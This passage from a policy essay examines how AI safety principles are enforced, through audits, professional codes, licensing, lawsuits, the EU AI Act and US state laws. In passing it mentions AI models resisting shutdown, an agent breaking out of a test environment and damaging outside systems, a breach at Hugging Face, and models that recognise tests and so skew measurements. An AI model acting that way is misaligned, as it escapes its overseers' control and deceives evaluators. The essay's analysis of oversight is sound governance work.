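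The objection is weaker for graceful failure than for corrigibility. An auditor checking for graceful failure can at least start from the requirements in IEEE 7009, but nobody has agreed which trials to run for corrigibility or how much resistance is too much. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a clear criterion for the most capable systems: a mathematical proof that the system will never resist being turned off. No developer can supply that proof for today's large language models. It suggests instead using AI to write software simple enough to verify.

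Supporters of early audits answer that auditors can start with a company's procedures. They can check whether the company named the people who may order a stop, held unannounced drills, recorded what went wrong, and tested again after fixing it. These checks don't require a theory of corrigibility, and a company that has never held a drill would fail under any such theory.

A process can be followed exactly and still fail. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm and let the run continue, so an auditor with a checklist could have ticked every item. Auditors therefore have to review some of the decisions themselves and ask whether the evidence at the time justified them.

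Auditors can already measure some results. They can time OpenAI's central stop control to test the company's claim that it works within 35 seconds. They can also test whether the model itself resists being stopped, and report the number of trials and the number of times it resisted, without calling the result a pass. A future working group could use those counts to set a threshold.

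## Penalties for breaking the principles

An auditor can find that a developer broke a promise, but others have to impose any penalty. A professional society can discipline members who break its code. A customer can write a principle into a contract, and an injured person can sue a developer for negligence. A legislature can also turn a principle into law and have a regulator enforce it.

Suppose a company runs a hacking test without checking for an open internet connection, and its AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment system. If the engineer in charge is an IEEE member, they could lose their membership. The hospital could sue, but it would have to show that a careful company would have made the check. A regulator might be able to fine the company, though possibly only for reporting the incident late.

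### What a society can do to its members

Under the bylaws in IEEE (2022), anyone may complain about a member within five years of the misconduct, or of its discovery if nobody could reasonably have found it sooner. If the complaint goes to a hearing, two-thirds of the hearing board must agree that the member materially broke the code of ethics or another rule, or seriously harmed the IEEE. Two-thirds of the directors present must then confirm the finding. The directors can officially reprimand the member, remove a senior grade of membership, or suspend or expel the member, but none of these penalties stops the member from building AI.

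The IEEE's directors don't have to announce penalties, so readers can't tell from the published notices how often the IEEE disciplines people. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension under the part of the code on how members treat other people, for conduct unrelated to product safety.

The ACM can also bar people from its conferences, stop them publishing in its journals or require community service. It rarely needs any of its remedies for breaches of its code of ethics. In early 2023 the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, of which 2 to 5 were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate.

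The society handles many more complaints about its own publications. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 376 complaints about publishing in the financial years 2017 to 2025, with 115 violations confirmed so far. In one case, conference organisers had added citations of their own work to other people's papers, and the ACM barred the main offender from its venues for 25 years. Such a ban is a heavy penalty for an academic, but a company that sells models through its own website does not need to publish with the ACM.

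A society can also protect members who keep to its code. In 1972 three engineers reported safety problems in the automatic train controls of San Francisco's new railway and lost their jobs. The IEEE filed a legal brief supporting them, arguing that engineers have a duty to practise ethically and that an employer can't dismiss them for doing so. The engineers settled out of court. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, written by a campaigner for such support, the IEEE stopped providing any in 1998. Its 2022 bylaws allow the directors to help an engineer whose livelihood is at risk, but don't oblige them to. Reliable help would probably do more for AI safety than the power to expel members, since a worried engineer has more to fear from an employer than from a society.

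### Whether a code changes what developers do

Even without penalties, a code might influence people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer, then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 situations. About half had first read a short version of the ACM code, which the researchers described as the backbone of the company's culture. The others had read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

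The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the background material.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The comparison group also got a reminder about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM's text adds to such a reminder. The groups were also small enough that a true difference of 10 percentage points would usually have gone undetected. On a question about collecting users' data, 28 per cent of the students with the code and 44 per cent of those without it chose the first option, and even that gap could be chance. Nobody in the experiment faced a penalty, so it can't show what effect a code with serious enforcement would have.

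One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggested that examples of real consequences may influence developers more than a code does. The students who knew the story may have differed from the others in other ways, but the idea is easy to try, and AI developers now have plenty of examples to teach from.

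The experiment is eight years old and predates today's language models. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. In other fields the evidence is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

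More recently, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, who decide what goes into a product and when it ships, and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. Leaders' commitment and company principles were associated with more responsible use of generative AI, with some practices up to fourteen times more likely. That figure probably compares odds. If so, a practice followed by 10 per cent of managers without this support, for example, would be followed by about 61 per cent with it.

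The managers reported their own behaviour, and companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways, so the survey can't prove that principles cause better practice. But the interviews suggest one reason a code aimed at individuals has little effect. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards set higher up. They felt able to take small steps alone, such as a team review, but needed the company's backing for an audit or a delayed launch.

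### Licensing AI engineers

In the United States, a civil engineer who designs a public bridge needs a state licence, because the authorities accept only plans that a licensed engineer has signed. No authority requires an engineer's signature before a company releases an AI model. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, so many people who design cars have no licence. That exemption would cover most AI developers even if a state counted their work as engineering.

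In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2018). A national software engineering exam, developed by a group that included two parts of the IEEE, followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams, dropped it after the April 2019 sitting because only 81 people had taken it in its first five sittings. Software engineers can still qualify through a computer engineering exam, which Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, recommends as the proper way to show that they can protect the public. Few people will sit a hard exam that neither the law nor their employer requires, so the low numbers don't show that a licence is useless.

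*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) makes the main case for compulsory licences, arguing that the main problem is the engineers who build AI, not the technology. Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* quotes Sharma's proposal that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI, and that they should develop technical standards for each field and police one another. This would give engineers some power against their employers. A manager who wants to skip a safety check can replace a reluctant engineer today, but would gain little by doing so if any replacement could lose their licence for agreeing. Software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, which a licence could have required them to do.

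One argument against licensing AI engineers is that it would be hard to set a useful exam. Nobody has agreed how to test whether a model will accept shutdown, whereas civil engineers agree on how to calculate the load on a beam, so examiners would have to test opinions or basic programming. Hundreds of people contribute to a large model, and no single engineer can vouch for all of it as one can for a bridge. A licence would also let a company blame an individual for a decision that its leaders made. As AI models write more of the code, a licence for human programmers would cover less of the work.

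A narrower licence would avoid some of these problems. Before a hacking test begins, a law could require a qualified, named person to certify that the test environment is isolated. That person could check a definite list, would know exactly what they were responsible for, and could refuse to sign. Anthropic's incidents of 2026 might not have happened if someone had needed to certify that the test environment had no internet connection.

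### Contracts and lawsuits

A contract can make a principle binding without new legislation. For example, a bank could require its supplier to stop an AI agent within 30 seconds of an order, prove this in a drill twice a year, and give a refund for each failure. Large customers can insist on such terms, but small ones usually accept the developer's terms, which tend to limit its liability. A contract also rarely helps outsiders, such as a hospital that is not a party to it.

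The hospital would probably have to sue for negligence. It would need to prove that the company owed it reasonable care, that the company fell short, and that this caused the damage. A professional standard can help show whether the company fell short. If a published standard calls for a check that the company left out, the hospital's expert witness can tell the court that careful developers carry out that check. If the company followed the standard, it can use that in its defence. A court would probably give more weight to a balloted standard such as IEEE 7009 than to the AGI committee's draft, which the IEEE never adopted.

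Following common practice is not a complete defence, however. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that an entire industry could be careless. An AI developer therefore can't excuse an insecure sandbox by showing that its competitors' sandboxes are also insecure.

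Treating developers as professionals could weaken that rule. Sharma notes that the legal scholar Bryan Choi has raised the idea of malpractice liability for software engineers. In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do. If courts judged AI engineers the same way while customary practice in the field was still poor, injured people might find it harder to win.

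Some recent laws give standards a definite legal effect. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence applies to state penalties, not injury claims.

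In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it is defective. Breaking a voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption, so European companies have a stronger reason to care about legal requirements than about those in a code.

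Courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for a language model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careful enough, and the settlement set no standard for other developers to follow.

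### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be in this category.

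The code covers the IEEE committee's four practical demands unevenly:

| IEEE principle | Closest part of the code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documents about the model; a readable chain of thought is one suggested safety measure | A set level of insight into the model's reasoning |
| Secure environments | Security against theft and insiders | A detailed procedure for isolating tests |
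| Graceful failure | General safety measures and reports of serious incidents | A defined safe mode |
| Corrigibility | Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must assess | A requirement that the model accept shutdown |

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can show compliance by keeping to the code, while one that doesn't has to show it in some other way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

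Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, and must take into account any commitments the company made under the code. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the response, so a fine within the first five months would have been surprisingly fast.

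### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion can be fined up to €1.2 billion. Below that threshold the limit is €15 million, even for a company with a turnover of €200 million, for which 3 per cent would be €6 million.

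The fixed amount makes the cap much harsher for small companies. €15 million is 7.5 per cent of the smaller company's turnover, while €1.2 billion is about 3 per cent of the larger one's. These are maximums, and the Commission must keep a fine proportionate. A large developer will also consider its chance of getting caught. If it puts that at 10 per cent, the expected loss from a €1.2 billion fine is €120 million, which might be less than it would lose by delaying a major product. For such a company, the power to withdraw a model from the European market is probably the greater threat.

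### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

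Under the law, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified on that ground.

The duty to follow the framework matters more than the fine, because it gives legal force to a promise that a company could previously drop without saying so. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act by themselves for long periods. Before the law took effect, this dispute over the framework's wording would have been a public relations matter. As under the Illinois audit law, though, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

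The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

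Without the deleted ban, a developer that publishes an honest framework, follows it and reports every incident can release a dangerous model without breaking either state's law. Opponents of the ban could fairly say that nobody knew how a court would decide which risks were unreasonable.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the White House Accord

On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it needs no special AI law to challenge a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It normally seeks an order to stop, and can ask for penalties if the company breaks that order. An inquiry can last for years and end without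 any action, so this one is not evidence that any company did anything wrong.

The White House Accord, which six companies had signed with President Trump a day earlier, has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. These are sensible measures, and several resemble what the IEEE committee wanted in 2016.

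A voluntary promise can still acquire some legal force. If a company falsely tells customers that an outside auditor checks its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A customer could also write the accord's terms into a contract. A company can avoid both risks by describing its commitments vaguely or publicly withdrawing from the accord. The Future of Life Institute expects companies to abandon voluntary commitments when keeping them would mean losing to a competitor. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits that prediction, though the pauses of 2026 are exceptions.

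### What enforcement has achieved

These rules mix duties to disclose what a company does with duties to be safe:

| Rule | What a company must disclose | What it must do about safety | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Documents about the model, serious incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
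| California SB 53 | Its framework, reports on new models, incidents | Follow its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Its framework, incidents | Follow its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable | None |

Only the EU's law requires a company to reduce the risks of its most capable models regardless of what its own policy promises. Perez finds that American state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give nobody the power to halt a running system. Disclosure still helps because auditors, journalists and courts can compare a company's published promises with what it did, but it helps much less if the public learns of a failure only after the harm has occurred.

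The clearest government interventions of 2026 came from outside AI safety law. The United States used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Perez, OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the government had only voluntary agreements to rely on. A June executive order had stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval. The government therefore influenced two releases within a month without a published test that either company could have tried to pass beforehand.

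The Future of Life Institute wants legally binding tests, with stricter ones for systems that combine more autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose system was strong in two of these would have to register before training it. Before release, national authorities would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below a set limit. The Institute compares this with American nuclear power plants, which need a study showing that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million.

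Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves that they have tested for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for a language model, and a model that recognises tests would make many of the measurements unreliable. A legal limit on overall risk would therefore tempt companies to produce precise numbers with little evidence. Legislators could begin with duties that an inspector can already check, such as confirming that the model is isolated before every hacking test, keeping logs where the model can't alter them, and holding unannounced shutdown drills. A regulator could then penalise a company for breaching one of these duties even if no harm followed.
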